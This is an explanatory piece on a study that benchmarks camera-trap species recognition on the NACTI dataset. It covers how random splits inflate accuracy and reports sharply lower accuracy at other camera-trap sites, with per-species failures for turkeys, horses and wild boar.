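A model can score highly on the NACTI (North America Camera Trap Images) benchmark and still perform poorly in the field. The dataset has 3.7 million pictures of 48 animal classes, and domestic cows make up more than half. Liu and Burghardt (2026), in *Benchmarking NACTI Species Recognition in Long-Tailed Regimes*, fine-tuned a ResNet-50 already trained on rainforest wildlife and reached 99.40% accuracy.

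Cows made up only about 12% of the images behind that figure, because Liu and Burghardt first limited each class to 100,000 images, which left 816,495 in total. They then split the images at random into training, validation and test sets. Camera traps take pictures in bursts, so nearly identical frames of one animal can appear in both training and test sets.

Liu and Burghardt also tested the networks on three other camera-trap collections. The table gives accuracy in per cent for networks whose learning rate fell whenever validation results stopped improving.

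| Loss | NACTI | ENA (eastern North America) | Missouri Camera Traps | Caltech Camera Traps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 99.34 | 48.3 | 31.9 | 62.1 |
| Focal loss | 99.31 | 49.8 | 22.5 | 63.0 |
| Class-weighted cross-entropy | 99.35 | 51.2 | 32.7 | 63.7 |
| LDAM | 99.40 | 52.6 | 35.7 | 63.8 |

On NACTI, LDAM improved on cross-entropy by 0.06 points. The learning-rate schedule helped far more, since cross-entropy without it scored 96.77%. LDAM improved on cross-entropy by more at the other sites, but scores there were still at least 35 points lower than on NACTI.

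All nine animals in the ENA test belong to NACTI's tail, and the best network's accuracy on them varied enormously:

| Animal | Test images | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Coyote | 344 | 87.8 |
| American black bear | 475 | 77.1 |
| Virginia opossum | 725 | 65.8 |
| Bobcat | 333 | 61.3 |
| Red fox | 413 | 54.7 |
| Eastern gray squirrel | 312 | 45.5 |
| Striped skunk | 297 | 21.6 |
| Wild turkey | 427 | 0.0 |
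| Horse | 63 | 0.0 |

Weighting every species equally gives an average of 46.0%, lower than the overall 52.6%. The network classified 28 of the 63 horse images as domestic cows and 19 as red deer. It labelled most of the turkeys either "unidentified bird" or "wild boar".

Horses and turkeys both had few training images, and those images differed from the test images. Horses in the NACTI images are often blurred or partly hidden, while many ENA images show horses at night in infrared light or show only part of the animal. The training images of turkeys are mostly sharp and well lit, but many of the test images are dark, blurred or cluttered.

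Even a class with many training images could fail at a new site. Wild boar is one of NACTI's head classes, yet the LDAM network recognised only 0.05% of the wild boar in the Missouri collection and mistook them mostly for red deer. Liu and Burghardt suggest that LDAM's smaller margins for common classes make those classes easier to misclassify under new conditions. But cross-entropy, which has no such margins, scored even lower on the Missouri collection as a whole. A simpler explanation may be that NACTI's many wild boar pictures cover too narrow a range of places and conditions.
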